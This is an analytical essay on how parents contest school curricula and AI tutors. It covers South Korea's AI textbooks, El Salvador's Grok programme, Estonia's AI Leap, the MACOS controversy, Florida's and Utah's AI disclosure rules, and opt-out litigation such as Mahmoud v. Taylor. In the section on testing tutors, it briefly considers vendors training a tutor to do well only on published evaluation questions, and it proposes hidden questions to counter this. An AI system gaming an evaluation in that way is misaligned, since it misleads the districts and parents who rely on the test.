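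### Why Daegu and Sejong differed

Voters in each of South Korea's 17 regions elect an education chief, and adoption of AI textbooks varied widely between regions. The Asia Business Daily's *[Exclusive] Low Adoption Rate of AI Digital Textbooks... Daegu Achieves 100%* reported that by mid-February 2025, 100% of schools in Daegu, a conservative city in the south-east, had chosen AI textbooks or planned to, compared with 8% in Sejong, where the education ministry is based. Most other reports put Daegu at 98%.

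These figures count schools that planned to use the textbooks, though reports often describe them as rates of use. A school's choice becomes final only after its operating committee, which includes parents and teachers, reviews it. The Asia Business Daily's *Less than Half a Month Before School Starts, 17% of Schools Nationwide* shows that by 14 February only 52% of Daegu's schools and 1% of Sejong's had finished this review. The audit's figures for actual use are national averages, so they don't show whether Daegu's pupils used the textbooks heavily or hardly at all.

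The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal foundation, thinks the regional gap reflects the country's political polarisation, since about 75% of Daegu's voters had chosen Yoon in 2022. That explanation fits Daegu and Sejong but fits other regions poorly. South Gyeongsang gave Yoon 58% of its votes, but only 10% of its schools chose the textbooks. Jeju's voters preferred his opponent, but 41% of its schools chose them.

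The regions' education chiefs explain more of the difference in adoption. They run without a party, but the Korean press usually labels them conservative or progressive, and in 2022 voters elected eight conservatives and nine progressives. The table groups the regions by the chief's label and by which presidential candidate won there that year. Each figure is the simple average of the regions' adoption rates in February 2025.

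| | Yoon came first | His opponent came first |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative education chief | 49% (6 regions) | 42.5% (2 regions) |
| Progressive education chief | 18.5% (4 regions) | 14% (5 regions) |

Regions with conservative chiefs had adoption rates about 30 points higher, whichever way they voted for president. The presidential vote made a difference of only about five points, and among the regions with conservative chiefs even that depends on Daegu. Without Daegu, the 49% falls to 39%. The sample is only seventeen regions, the labels are rough, and Busan's conservative chief had lost office two months earlier. Still, regions that voted alike adopted at different rates, which suggests that parents' party loyalty was not the main cause.

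Education chiefs could influence schools' supposedly free choice. The Asia Business Daily's *Is AI Textbook 'Autonomous' Selection Justified?* reports that a teachers' union accused Daegu's chief, Kang Eun-hee, of leaving the words "autonomous selection" out of the letter to schools, and said principals pressed reluctant teachers to agree. This is one side's account, since the union opposed the textbooks and was filing a criminal complaint against Kang. But neighbouring North Gyeongsang also had a conservative chief and voted for Yoon almost as heavily, and its adoption rate was only 45%, so something specific to Daegu must also have raised its rate. Besides any pressure, Daegu's teachers may have had more preparation, because Kang had promoted the textbooks as a revolution in classroom teaching.

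Pressure to adopt also came from the ministry. The Asia Business Daily's *If AI Textbook Adoption Rate Is Low, Special Support Cut?* describes a claim that the ministry would reduce grants for digital projects in regions with adoption rates below 15%. The ministry denied any uniform cut, but acknowledged that it would consider adoption when assigning support staff. Gwangju's chief publicly objected that the plan would halve one of the grants.

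Readiness probably mattered to individual schools, but it is a poor explanation for Sejong, where most schools are new. Encouragement could also create readiness. In North Gyeongsang, a third of schools were willing to adopt AI textbooks in January and more than half were after preparations in February, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Gyeongbuk Office of Education to Introduce AI Digital Textbooks*.

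Data on individual schools would help separate these explanations. All the schools in Gyeonggi, the populous province around Seoul, have the same education chief, so if adoption there followed how neighbourhoods voted, then party or values would matter more than the table suggests. Records of devices and teacher training from before 2025 would help test whether readiness explains adoption. School committee minutes might show whether parents argued about screens, fees or the president.

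Separating values from party loyalty would take an experiment. Researchers could describe the same software to parents across the country, tell a randomly chosen half that Yoon's government had proposed it, and compare the two groups' answers. Without such an experiment, the gap between Daegu and Sejong mostly shows how much an education chief can influence what schools adopt, and is weak evidence of whether parents in Daegu wanted AI textbooks.

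### The earlier fight over history textbooks

South Korea had abandoned another national textbook eight years earlier. In October 2015 the government of President Park Geun-hye, also a conservative, announced that a single state-issued history textbook would replace the competing commercial ones by March 2017. The government said the existing books leaned left and were too kind to North Korea. Liberals accused it of whitewashing the military ruler Park Chung-hee, the president's father. More than 400 Korean history professors opposed the plan, and a poll found that about half of the public opposed it and 36% supported it.

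Parliament impeached Park over a corruption scandal in December 2016. Later that month the ministry put off the compulsory book for a year and said schools would then choose between it and the commercial ones. Only one high school signed up to try it early, and parents there went to court to stop it. Park's liberal successor, Moon Jae-in, scrapped the book in May 2017, within days of taking office.

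The AI textbooks followed the same course. The government ordered them and then retreated after the president's impeachment, and the other party cancelled them. After 2017, it was predictable that a compulsory textbook without support from both parties might not outlast the president. One publisher's employee told Choi that education policy changed "depending on who holds political power". Kang Eun-hee was involved in both cases, having served on the ruling party's history textbook committee in 2015 as a member of parliament.

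The earlier dispute was a poor guide to what people would object to. The parents who signed the 2024 petition were worried about devices, and they organised months before Yoon lost power. An AI textbook for mathematics also had no obvious political slant. The resemblance between the two cases may also be partly coincidence, because neither president lost office over a textbook. If Yoon had stayed in office, the veto might have held, and the AI textbooks might have remained an option, adopted by a third of schools but opened by few pupils.

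### El Salvador and Grok

El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, faces no such opposition, since his party and its allies hold nearly all the seats in the legislature. On 11 December 2025, Bukele and Elon Musk announced that they would bring Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, to the country's public schools. xAI (2025) promised tutoring for more than a million pupils in over 5,000 schools within two years. The tutor would match the national curriculum and adjust to each pupil's pace and preferences. xAI gave no technical details, according to The Tico Times' *Bukele and Elon Musk Bring Grok AI to El Salvador Public Schools* (2025).

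The content of the tutor's answers was an issue in El Salvador from the start, because Grok had posted antisemitic content only five months earlier. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's 'MechaHitler' Grok Backs El Salvador to Bring 'AI-Powered' Education* reports critics' concerns about surveillance and ideological influence under a government already criticized as authoritarian. The government had also recently banned inclusive language, such as the gender-neutral *niñe* (child), in state schools. A tutor that follows the curriculum would presumably have to observe the ban, whatever individual families prefer.

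Schools had begun using virtual tutors before the agreement. Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026) describes a reform, supported by the World Bank, that started in ten schools in 2024. The reform also gives teachers new tools and tracks pupils' learning. By September 2026 it had reached more than 1,000 schools, and Bukele wanted to extend it to the whole public system within 18 months. It is unclear how much of this tutoring comes from Grok. Martínez's *Bukele anticipa “noticias fantásticas” sobre Grok en escuelas* (2026) reports that in August Bukele promised "fantastic news" in reply to a post by Musk about Grok in Salvadoran schools.

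Carranza (2026) reports in *Bukele sale al paso de críticas y defiende la reforma educativa* that 1,198 pupils from 171 pilot schools scored about the same as the averages for Germany and Sweden on PISA for Schools, a test that individual schools can take. Critics questioned the comparison. Bukele replied that the results did not represent the country and were not due to AI tutors alone, because the schools had also received better buildings, internet connections and teacher training.

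That answer was reasonable, but the test still leaves a lot unexplained. It covered an average of seven pupils per school, so the result depends heavily on how the organisers picked them. The government had also chosen schools that already had basic facilities and were willing to take part. Their willingness is the nearest thing to consent in the Salvadoran programme, and a national rollout would include schools that never volunteered. A column in Diario Co Latino's *Economía e IA* (2026) criticised Bukele for promoting AI tutors during an economic crisis. This objection is about priorities, so better test scores would not answer it.

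### Estonia's AI Leap

Estonia started with older pupils, who were already using AI. In February 2025, President Alar Karis and the education ministry announced AI Leap, a programme run jointly with private companies. The name recalls Tiger Leap, which brought computers and the internet to Estonian schools in the late 1990s. AI Leap began that September with about 20,000 pupils in tenth and eleventh grades, and trained teachers before pupils received accounts. Its organisers planned to add vocational schools and the next group of tenth-graders in 2026.

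The software was a version of ChatGPT that IBTimes UK calls "tailor-made" for secondary schools. Researchers at the University of Tartu worked with OpenAI on the Estonian-language service so that it would respond to pupils' questions with questions. More than 90% of high school pupils had said in a survey that they already used chatbots for schoolwork, and many Estonians feared that pupils were letting chatbots think for them. The programme's leaders shared that fear and included the limits and harms of AI in the training.

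Estonian officials could therefore present AI Leap as an improvement on what pupils were already doing at home. South Korea's ministry could not say that to the parents of eight-year-olds, because its plan would have increased the children's screen time. Estonia's small population of about 1.4 million and its long record of successful digital projects probably also made parents more willing to trust the government with AI Leap.

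## Does telling parents what is taught settle a dispute?

South Korea announced its AI textbooks two years before they reached classrooms, and parents used some of that time to organise against them. American parents have more often complained that they were told too late, as in Haverford and Bend. Legislators usually answer that complaint by giving parents a right to see what schools teach. How much this helps depends on how parents react to what they see. The first prominent local critic of one American course in the 1970s had read it.

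### Man: A Course of Study

Man: A Course of Study (MACOS) was a social science course for ten-year-olds. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency, paid for its development in the 1960s, and the psychologist Jerome Bruner led the work. Pupils considered what is human about human beings, how they got that way and how they can become more so. They studied salmon and herring gulls, then watched films of the traditional life of the Netsilik, an Inuit people of the Canadian Arctic. Bunk's *Curriculum Wars*, a review of a book on school politics, reports that the course reached 1,700 schools in 47 states.

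Bruner's team wanted children to see the Netsilik as people who faced the same problems as everyone else in a much harsher place. Some of their solutions were grim. In one story, a family moving camp leaves an old woman behind on the ice. The lesson was meant to help pupils understand why a family might do this, and it did not condemn the family. Critics called this moral relativism, the view that right and wrong depend on one's culture.

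The earliest local dispute began in Lake City, Florida, in the autumn of 1970. Don Glenn, a fundamentalist minister whose daughter was taking the course in sixth grade, asked for a copy of the materials. After examining them, he denounced the course and linked it to humanism, socialism, gun control and evolution.

John Conlan, a Republican congressman from Arizona, later took the campaign to Washington. *Eskimos and Hippie Yippee Philosophy* (2005), a post on the anthropology blog Savage Minds, quotes his claim that the course "brainwashes children with a dishonest view of man". *Man the Hunter, Man the Hunted*, a history conference paper, describes his argument that the Netsilik were a bad moral model for American children.

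In March 1975, under pressure from congressmen, the NSF suspended all funding for the course while it reviewed the course's merit, according to *Congressmen Attack Program That DeVore Helped*, a student newspaper report from that April. Peter Dow, who ran the project, replied that school boards and parents, not Congress, should judge a curriculum. Conlan proposed that congressional committees approve the NSF's curriculum projects. Opponents called this censorship, and the House narrowly rejected it. Congress's auditors, the GAO, also examined how the NSF and the course's developer had run the project.

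MACOS never recovered. Hegeman (2021), in *Arctic Pedagogy*, argues that when Congress ended the course's funding, it effectively ended national curriculum reform too. In 1999, Education Week grouped MACOS with the "New Math" of the 1960s as a project that failed to take hold and led Congress to cut back the NSF's curriculum work. A rival explanation is that the NSF dropped the course to avoid a scandal over how it had presented reviewers' opinions of the grant. Both explanations could be true, since a hostile congressman gives an agency good reason to fear a scandal.

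Glenn's reaction suggests that openness will not always calm parents. Some of Kanawha County's protesters relied on fliers that attributed passages to the wrong books, so an accurate copy might have changed a few minds. But Glenn objected even though he had an accurate copy. Some of his charges were far-fetched, but he was right that the course invited children to question what they took for granted, which its designers regarded as its main merit. More information can correct parents' mistakes about what a course contains, but it cannot make them want the course for their ten-year-olds.

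### The right to inspect

In 1974, the year before it debated MACOS, Congress passed an education law that gave parents some inspection rights. One part, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), lets parents inspect their own child's school records. Another part opened teaching materials to parents, but only in federally supported programmes that tried out unproven teaching methods. In 1978 Senator Orrin Hatch added a rule that schools in federally supported programmes needed a parent's consent before requiring psychological tests or treatment that probed subjects such as politics, sex or family conflict. The rules on teaching materials and consent grew into what is now the Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment, which also restricts surveys of pupils' political beliefs.

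Congress widened the right to inspect in the No Child Left Behind Act, which took effect in 2002. A school district that takes federal education money must now have a policy that lets parents inspect, on request, any instructional material in their child's curriculum. The law defines instructional material as instructional content "provided to a student, regardless of its format", and excludes tests. An AI tutor's reply to a pupil seems to fit the definition, though the drafters were thinking of websites and films. But parents must know the tutor exists before they can ask, and the law gives them no power to change what they find.

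Campaigners also used these rights. In the mid-1980s conservative groups, including Phyllis Schlafly's Eagle Forum, circulated a form letter that parents could send to schools under the Hatch amendment. Parents could use it to demand that schools get their written consent before their child took part in a long list of activities, including lessons on nuclear war, evolution and moral dilemmas. Hatch complained that these groups were reading his law far too broadly.

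Nobody seems to have tested whether disclosure calms disputes by comparing similar districts where only some opened their materials to parents. Florida's school libraries offer a rough substitute. A 2022 state law required elementary schools to publish searchable lists of their library books. PEN America, a writers' organisation that opposes book bans, counted 566 removals in Florida schools in 2021–22 and more than 4,500 in 2023–24. The lists probably made it easier to object, but they cannot be the only cause of the rise, because a 2023 law also required schools to withdraw a book within five school days if someone objected to its sexual content.

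A small number of people also seem to make heavy use of disclosure. When The Washington Post analysed more than 1,000 book challenges from 2021–22, it found that 11 people had filed 60% of them. Kanawha County's display drew few residents, but the one board member who read the books started a movement. A district that publishes more should therefore expect most parents to ignore the material and a handful to read it closely, sometimes with help from a national group.

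Hiding the material only postpones the argument and gives parents who find out by accident a second grievance. Open materials also make a decision more legitimate, even if they don't make people accept it, because a parent who loses a vote after reading the book has been treated better than one who never knew there was a vote.

### What Florida requires

Florida's legislature failed to pass an AI bill in 2026, although Governor Ron DeSantis had made it a priority (News Service of Florida, *New Requirement for Schools*). A version described by the Miami Herald would have required schools to identify an AI tool before giving pupils logins, explain its purpose and tell parents how to opt out. The state education department then put similar requirements into a rule, which the State Board of Education approved on 16 September (WLRN, *Florida approves statewide AI rules for K-12 schools and colleges*,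 2026). Rule 6A-1.0957 gives school districts and charter schools until 1 July 2027 to adopt matching policies.

The text is in the Florida Department of Education's *Internet Safety Policy*. It covers software that uses generative AI and that a school provides to pupils for purposes such as instruction, tutoring, practice or feedback. That includes Khanmigo, but excludes a teacher's own use of AI to plan lessons and the general chatbots that most pupils use, such as ChatGPT on a phone.

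When a district approves such a tool, it must send parents a notice in plain language. The notice must name the tool, list the grades and subjects, describe how pupils will interact with it and explain how to object to its content. If pupils will use the tool directly, the notice must also let parents opt their child in. This reverses the default in the legislature's bill, which can greatly change how many children take part. WFTV's *Parents will have to approve AI usage in Florida schools* (2026) reports that the task force behind the guidelines debated which default to choose.

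Parents who don't opt in must be told about an alternative without AI that is "substantively comparable in instructional quality and access". Maya Israel, a University of Florida professor on the task force, told WFTV that substitutes are hard to find because a paper exercise cannot adjust to the pupil as an AI tutor can. If she is right, the alternative will be worse than the rule allows unless the tutor adds little.

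The rule sends objections to content through the process Florida already uses for books. The statute, published by the Florida Senate, requires a simple objection form on the district's homepage and lets parents and other residents offer evidence that a material fails the state's criteria, for instance if it reached pupils without public notice and a hearing. The Florida Department of Education says that when a parent challenges a formally adopted book, a hearing officer runs a hearing before the school board, whose decision is final. For other classroom and library materials, a parent can ask the state for a special magistrate to check whether the district properly considered the objection, according to the department's *Materials Used in a Classroom or School Libraries*.

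That process fits a book because the book stays the same while people argue about it. Suppose a father complains that an AI tutor told his daughter that the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's programme of public works and regulation, prolonged the Depression. The district cannot withdraw the reply, since the tutor may never write it again in those words. The district could switch off the tutor for everyone, or ask the vendor to change an instruction, then test the change by asking the tutor the same question many times. The rule leaves districts to decide what the "content" of a tutor is.

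The father would at least have the reply. Florida requires AI tools to keep records of pupils' interactions for at least 30 days so that parents can inspect them, and districts may read them to check that they are accurate and meet state standards. But if a vendor keeps records only for the minimum period, a parent who asks on 1 March will get February's conversations and nothing from the autumn. A parent who wants to know whether the tutor leans one way over a whole course would have to ask every month.

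Districts must also keep a public list of approved tools. For each tool, they must tell the state which grades and subjects it is used in, how often pupils use it and for how long. Vendors must disclose known "instructional limitations" and any independent studies of effectiveness, but a tool can be approved without such studies. The rule requires tools to be "viewpoint neutral" but doesn't require anyone to publish evidence that they are. Tools for pupils up to fifth grade need an additional review.

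The only type of tool the rule bans districts from using outright is AI designed, marketed or configured to meet a pupil's social or emotional needs, simulate friendship, or build a relationship that keeps the pupil typing. The ban would clearly have covered MagicSchool's "new best friend" Raina. It is less clear whether it covers a mathematics tutor instructed to reassure a child who writes "I'm too stupid for this".

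Other parts of the rule leave the choice to each parent, but here the state has decided for everyone, on a question that divided Autenrieth's experts. A mother who wants a tutor to comfort her anxious son cannot opt him in. The state's teachers' union supports rules that protect children, but its president, Andrew Spar, told Florida Phoenix that teachers should not get extra work without extra support. Sending notices, tracking replies and running two versions of a lesson would be a lot of work. Florida Phoenix's *DeSantis administration moving to regulate AI from pre-K to Ph.D* (2026) had described most of the rule's provisions from a draft in August.

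### Utah's version

Utah's equivalent, R277-334, took effect on 8 October 2026, according to the Utah State Board of Education's *Rules in Process*, which also shows an amendment on the board's agenda for 5 November. The provisions below come from the board's 4 June draft, *Classroom Technology and Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), so details may have changed.

The June draft required much less in the notice. When a class used generative AI, the school would have to tell parents in writing what it intended to use the AI for, and link to the district's "metadata dictionary", an online record of the tools the district uses and the pupil data they handle. Schools would not need parents' permission for ordinary classroom use, but they would need written consent before a high school student took an optional "sandbox" course, where pupils experiment with AI under supervision.

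The draft was stronger than Florida's rule in two other ways. A district would have to hold a public meeting and hear comments before adopting its policy, and parents could ask for access to their child's school device, account logins and browsing history. If the software saved what the tutor had written, a parent who could log in as the child might be able to read all of it without waiting for a records request. The Utah Code also requires districts to tell parents which classroom uses of AI they allow and which they prohibit.

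The state board's staff wrote sample documents to help districts comply, which in August were still awaiting final approval. The *Utah Instructional Technology and Artificial Intelligence Model Policy and Implementation Resource* includes a notice template with three entries: the tool's name, a brief description of its purpose and the link. Its sample letter to parents says that AI "supports—not replaces—high-quality teaching" and that teachers remain responsible. Few people would disagree with the letter, and a district could send it unchanged whatever its tutor told pupils about the Civil War.

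### A notice for an invented tutor

Florida asks for more than Utah, so its notice is the better test. Suppose a district buys an AI tutor called Marlow, which does not exist, for eighth-grade history and civics. A careful administrator might send this:

| What Florida requires | What the district writes |
|---|---|
| Name | Marlow |
| Grades and subjects | Grade 8, United States history and civics |
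| Nature of the interaction | Your child types questions and Marlow replies. Marlow also gives automated feedback on written answers. |
| How to object to content | Use the objection form on the district's homepage. The form lists a person to contact. |
| Permission and alternative | Your child will use Marlow only if you return the attached form. Otherwise your child will use a printed workbook covering the same topics, with written feedback from the teacher. |

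This notice is clear, honest and probably better than most letters from school, but it fits equally well with tutors that would answer the same question very differently. Suppose a pupil asks Marlow whether Robert E. Lee, the Confederate general, was a traitor. The vendor's system prompt might forbid Marlow to judge historical figures, so it would list what people have said for and against Lee. The prompt might instead tell Marlow to begin with the Constitution's definition of treason, which includes waging war against the United States, and to press the pupil for a conclusion. Or it might tell Marlow to refer the question to the teacher. Parents would disagree strongly about which of these is best.

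The notice also leaves out whose model Marlow runs on, whether Marlow praises a weak essay before correcting it, and whether it treats a pupil differently after learning that he is an immigrant. It does not mention that the vendor could replace the model in October. Parents could learn how Marlow answers only if someone questioned it repeatedly and wrote down the results, which the rule does not require the district to do.

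The rule deals mostly with screens, data and late notice, which are also parents' main complaints. A notice written to address those complaints will disappoint a parent who wants to know what their child is taught about Robert E. Lee.

### What a district could publish

Districts could disclose much more about a tutor's answers, starting with the system prompt. It is usually short enough for a parent to read, and it shows deliberate choices by the vendor, such as having the tutor withhold answers or avoid elections. Vendors may object that the prompt is a trade secret, or that pupils who read it will find ways around it. Both objections have some merit, but Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its own Claude apps, and xAI began publishing Grok's in 2025 after an unauthorised change to them publicly embarrassed the company. A tutoring vendor with a stronger case for secrecy than theirs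 could publish only the passages on contested subjects and let the district read the rest in confidence.

Parents can't fully predict how an AI tutor will behave from its system prompt, because the model may not follow the prompt closely. For instance, parents who read "offer varied problems" would expect more variety than Tan and colleagues got from their models.

A district could also publish the model's name and version, with a log of changes. Each entry would need only a date and a sentence, such as "4 August: moved to a newer model" or "12 September: tutor now opens by default". The log would reveal little that could help a competitor, so commercial secrecy is a weak reason not to publish it. It could miss some changes, because a developer may change a rented model without announcing it, although some offer fixed, dated versions. In its sample review form, Utah already suggests that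 districts consider changes to a tool's features when they check it. Parents could learn from the log that something had changed, but not whether the tutor's answers were different.

To find that out, somebody has to test the tutor. A district could write 40 contested questions in history, civics, science and literature, and ask each one 100 times from a test account. Reviewers, or another model whose work they spot-check, would sort the 4,000 answers by whether the tutor took a side, set out several arguments, asked the pupil a question first or declined. The district would publish the counts with a few typical answers to each question, and repeat the test after every entry in the log.

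The district should ask each question many times because the tutor's answers vary. Suppose the tutor took a side on Lee in 10 of 100 answers in May and in 22 of 100 in October. If the tutor had not changed, chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in fifty. With ten answers each time, a rise from one to two would not be evidence of a change. But across 40 questions, chance alone would produce roughly one gap as large as the Lee gap in each round, so the district should run the Lee question again before it accuses the vendor.

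Vendors could train or instruct a tutor to do well only on the published questions, as schools sometimes teach to a test. Keeping half the questions private until after each round, and replacing some every year, would make this harder. People will also argue over who writes the questions and what counts as taking a side. Those arguments are worth having in public, since they concern 40 sentences that everyone can read. A test of single questions will still miss how a tutor answers a stubborn pupil in the tenth reply of a long conversation.

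Some states may soon require part of this work without showing parents the results. *Guardrails for AI-Powered Educational Tools in K-12 Schools* (2026) is a model law from ExcelinEd, the education group that former Florida governor Jeb Bush founded. It would require vendors to keep records of every chat, track accuracy, bias and errors, and give officials a yearly summary of the results. Parents could ask to see the chat records, but districts would have to tell families only that they use the tool and what its instructional purpose is. A state that adopted the model could send families the yearly summary at almost no extra cost.

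### Transcripts, privacy and volume

Real conversations with the tutor are the best evidence of what pupils hear, but they are the hardest to publish. Removing names is not enough, because a child in a small town may identify herself by mentioning her brother's arrest or the farm where she lives. Teachers and parents of differing views could instead use test accounts to talk to the tutor as pupils would, and publish those transcripts in full because they would contain no child's words. They will not think of everything that pupils ask, so the district would still need a few named reviewers to read a sample of real conversations in confidence.

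Florida's 30-day records raise a different privacy problem, because the reader may be the pupil's own parent. A fourteen-year-old might ask a health tutor about contraception, or a civics tutor whether the police would believe a child who reported her father. Many parents think they have a right to see such questions, and federal law generally supports them until the pupil turns 18 or goes to college. Other parents would rather their children had somewhere private to ask. Schools should at least tell pupils, before they start, who can read what they type. Some pupils will then ask ChatGPT at home instead, and the school will have no record of it.

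An AI tutor produces too many conversations for anyone to rely on reading them all. If 5,000 pupils each have two conversations a week for 36 weeks, that makes 360,000 conversations a year. At three minutes each, reading them would take 18,000 hours, or about nine people working full time. Kanawha County's 325 titles were already too much for nearly everyone to read. The test results solve most of this problem, because a parent can read a table of 40 questions in ten minutes, and a journalist or skeptical grandparent can download all 4,000 answers.

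A suspicious grandfather will find the worst of the 4,000 answers and post it online. If the district has published how often the tutor gives such answers, it can reply that the tutor wrote something like it twice in 100 attempts, and anyone can check. A district that has published nothing can only ask people to take its word. Publishing may still not persuade people who already distrust the district, as Kanawha County found when it sent the real textbooks home.

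Marlow's district could cover all of this by adding four sentences to the notice: "On political and moral questions, Marlow gives the main arguments and does not say which is right. In our May test it followed this rule in 94 of every 100 answers. It did worst on questions about Robert E. Lee and abortion, and you can read those answers on our website. We will repeat the test and write to you again if the company changes the model." Some parents would refuse permission because of the results on Lee and abortion, and others because Marlow does not say which argument is right.

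## Do opt-outs settle a dispute?

Opt-outs do not always settle a dispute. They let a family that dislikes the notice about Marlow keep its child away from the tutor while the school keeps its course. Kanawha County's board promised in 1974 to excuse pupils from objectionable books, but the boycott went on. In the two leading American court cases, schools first offered opt-outs and then withdrew them, and the parents sued.

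### Hawkins County

In 1983 the schools of Hawkins County, Tennessee, began using a Holt, Rinehart and Winston reading series in grades one to eight. Vicki Frost, who called herself a born-again Christian, found a story about telepathy in her daughter's sixth-grade reader. The school's principal agreed that pupils whose parents objected could leave the room during reading and work from an older textbook. In November the school board voted unanimously to end such arrangements, and schools briefly suspended several children who still refused to read the books.

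Seven families sued. Frost testified that she had spent more than 200 hours studying the series and sorted the offending passages into 17 categories, including evolution, pacifism and magic. She could accept an occasional reference to some of these topics, but she objected to the series "as a whole". In 1986 a federal judge ordered the schools to excuse the children from reading class so their parents could teach them reading at home, and awarded the families $51,531.

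The families lost on appeal in *Mozert v. Hawkins County Board of Education* (1987), when all three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit voted to overturn the order. Chief Judge Lively wrote that the Constitution stops a government from making people act against their religion or profess a belief they reject. Hawkins County had only required pupils to read the stories, discuss them and listen to their classmates, and pupils were free to answer with the Bible's view. The court held that exposing pupils to offensive ideas in this way does not violate religious freedom unless the school also compels them to affirm or deny a belief.

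The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as Education Week reported. Most of the children had already moved to home schooling, religious schools or public schools in other counties. One returned because the family could not afford anything else.

### Montgomery County

Montgomery County, Maryland, has about 160,000 pupils and one of the most religiously diverse populations in the country. In October 2022 its school board announced new English books with gay and transgender characters, including several picture books for elementary schools. In *Prince & Knight*, a prince falls in love with the knight who helps him fight a dragon, and the whole kingdom celebrates their wedding. That school year, schools told parents when teachers would read the books and excused children whose parents objected. In March 2023 the board announced that it would end both the notices and the opt-outs.

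Officials said they had received many opt-out requests and that staff had to remember which pupils could see which books, according to Education Week (2024). They also argued that pupils with gay parents would feel stigmatised when classmates left the room. The county's guidelines had always allowed for such a reversal. They let schools refuse religious requests that became "too frequent or too burdensome", according to *Mahmoud v. McKnight* (U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, 2023). Parents could therefore rely on the opt-out only while few of them requested it.

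More than 1,000 parents signed a petition to restore the opt-outs, and hundreds came to board meetings, many of them Muslim or Ethiopian Orthodox. Three families of Muslim, Catholic and Ukrainian Orthodox faith sued. Two lower courts ruled against them for reasons similar to those in *Mozert*. Bellwether (2025), an education consultancy, notes that most appeals courts at the time required proof of coercion.

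In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed those rulings by six votes to three. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a school burdens parents' religion when it requires their children to attend instruction that poses "a very real threat of undermining" the beliefs the parents want to pass on. He took the phrase from a 1972 case in which Amish parents won the right to keep their children out of high school. Judges applying this test must consider the family's particular beliefs, what the school requires, the child's age, and whether the school presents the material neutrally or in a way that is hostile to religion and presses pupils to conform.

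The majority called the picture books "unmistakably normative" because they present some values as things to celebrate and others as things to reject. Alito argued that a very young child who sees a whole kingdom cheering a wedding will probably conclude that the wedding is good in every respect. He also relied heavily on the board's guidance to teachers. If a pupil said a character could not be a boy if he was born a girl, the suggested reply began "That comment is hurtful".

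Once parents show such a burden, the school must prove that it has a compelling reason and no less restrictive way to achieve its aim. The board said that opt-outs had become unworkable. Alito answered that the board already excused pupils from sex education, as Maryland law requires, and ran separate lessons for many children learning English. If so many parents objected to the new books that the schools could not cope, he wrote, the board had caused the problem itself.

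Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the majority's test amounted to an exposure test. Nearly every children's book has a moral, she wrote, and a picture book about female astronauts could offend a family that believes in traditional roles for women. The country has more than 370 religious groups, so schools would have to guess which lessons might offend which families and write separate homework and exams for the children they excused. Most states that allow opt-outs limit them to one course or unit, which a central office can manage. She expected many districts to avoid the expense by dropping anything likely to draw an objection, which would in effect give a few parents a veto over what everyone's children learn.

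### The settlement and later rulings

The case ended on 19 February 2026 with a permanent court order that both sides had accepted. According to ReligiousLiberty.TV (2026), the board must email parents descriptions of books and videos about family life and human sexuality before each marking period and let parents excuse their children. The district also paid the parents $1.5 million, as its spokesperson confirmed in Bloomberg Law's *Maryland County Will Pay $1.5 Million to End LGBTQ+ Books Case* (2026). K-12 Dive reported that a court will supervise compliance, but that the order binds only Montgomery County.

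Lawyers disagree about how far the Supreme Court's reasoning extends. Uddin argues in *When inclusion becomes compulsion* that it is narrow, because the parents won on a combination of young children, moral messages and a ban on opting out. In their article *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2026), Katskee and Lupu expect the reasoning to affect every subject and grade. The Congressional Research Service takes neither side in *Free Exercise of Religion at School* (2025) and says it is unclear how courts will decide which lessons threaten a child's religious development.

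So far courts have both limited and extended *Mahmoud*. In *Mirabelli v. Bonta*, a dispute over whether California schools must tell parents about a child's gender transition, a federal appeals court refused to apply it. The Supreme Court then sided with the parents in an unsigned emergency ruling, which Katskee and Lupu regard as a sign that parents' rights under *Mahmoud* will spread from lessons to how schools are run. In December 2025 the Court also told a lower court to reconsider an Amish challenge to New York's school vaccine rules in light of *Mahmoud*. People other than religious conservatives can use the case too. The Congressional Research Service found at least one court that had cited it against a law requiring the Ten Commandments in classrooms.

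### How many families use an opt-out

Far fewer Montgomery County parents have used the restored opt-out than campaigned for it. By 18 September 2025, 43 families had asked to excuse a child, K-12 Dive reported. The Banner, a Maryland news outlet, counted 56 families in the first four months of the school year and obtained about 80 of their forms through a public records request. Most of the children were in elementary school.

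Parents used the forms to object to gay and transgender characters, but also to a collection of Anne Frank's stories, a picture book about a girl's hijab, and the *Iliad* and *Odyssey*, which a family of Jehovah's Witnesses rejected for their mythology. One parent refused *All American Boys*, a novel about police brutality, because of its violence and language, but asked for another book on institutional racism. A teacher could grant that request and still achieve the purpose of the lesson.

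These small numbers do not prove that the board invented the burden in 2023. According to the dissent, many of the earlier requests were not religious, and parents must now sign a statement that the material interferes with their sincere religious beliefs. Some of the strongest objectors had also left the schools. Two of the three families who sued had moved their sons to private schools, and a mother from an allied parents' group had withdrawn her disabled daughter at an estimated cost of at least $25,000 a year. Teachers may also be using the disputed books less, which would leave parents with less to refuse.

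Some parents may not know enough to object. Montgomery County Public Schools now sends home a one-page summary of themes and main texts for each marking period. The district's *What is Your Child Learning in the Classroom?* (2025) calls it the "Refrigerator Curriculum" because it is meant to go on the fridge. The parents' lawyer, Eric Baxter, told The Banner that families need more detail.

People can value the right to opt out without using it. Rosalind Hanson, who leads the county's chapter of Moms for Liberty, had not filled in an opt-out form but said she appreciated having the option. In a Florida State University survey, 61% of Americans supported opt-outs from lessons that conflict with a family's religion. In a separate experiment by University of Southern California researchers, support fell when people first read a teacher's case against opt-outs.

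Nobody seems to have published what it costs to run the opt-outs, and The Banner could not establish whether they proved as burdensome as feared. Even if each of the 80 forms had taken staff ten hours, the work would have cost perhaps $50,000, while the settlement alone cost $1.5 million. Three months before the settlement, the Washington Examiner's *Montgomery County is still keeping parents in the dark* (2025), an opinion piece hostile to the district, put public spending on the case at nearly $2 million.

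### Why a small share can affect many classes

Even a low opt-out rate can affect a large share of teachers. If 2% of families opted out, independently of one another, the chance that all 25 children in a class stayed in would be 0.98^25, or about 60%. About 40% of classes would then have at least one child who needed something else to do. At a 5% opt-out rate, about 72% of classes would. At Montgomery County's rate, roughly 58 pupils in 160,000, under 1% would.

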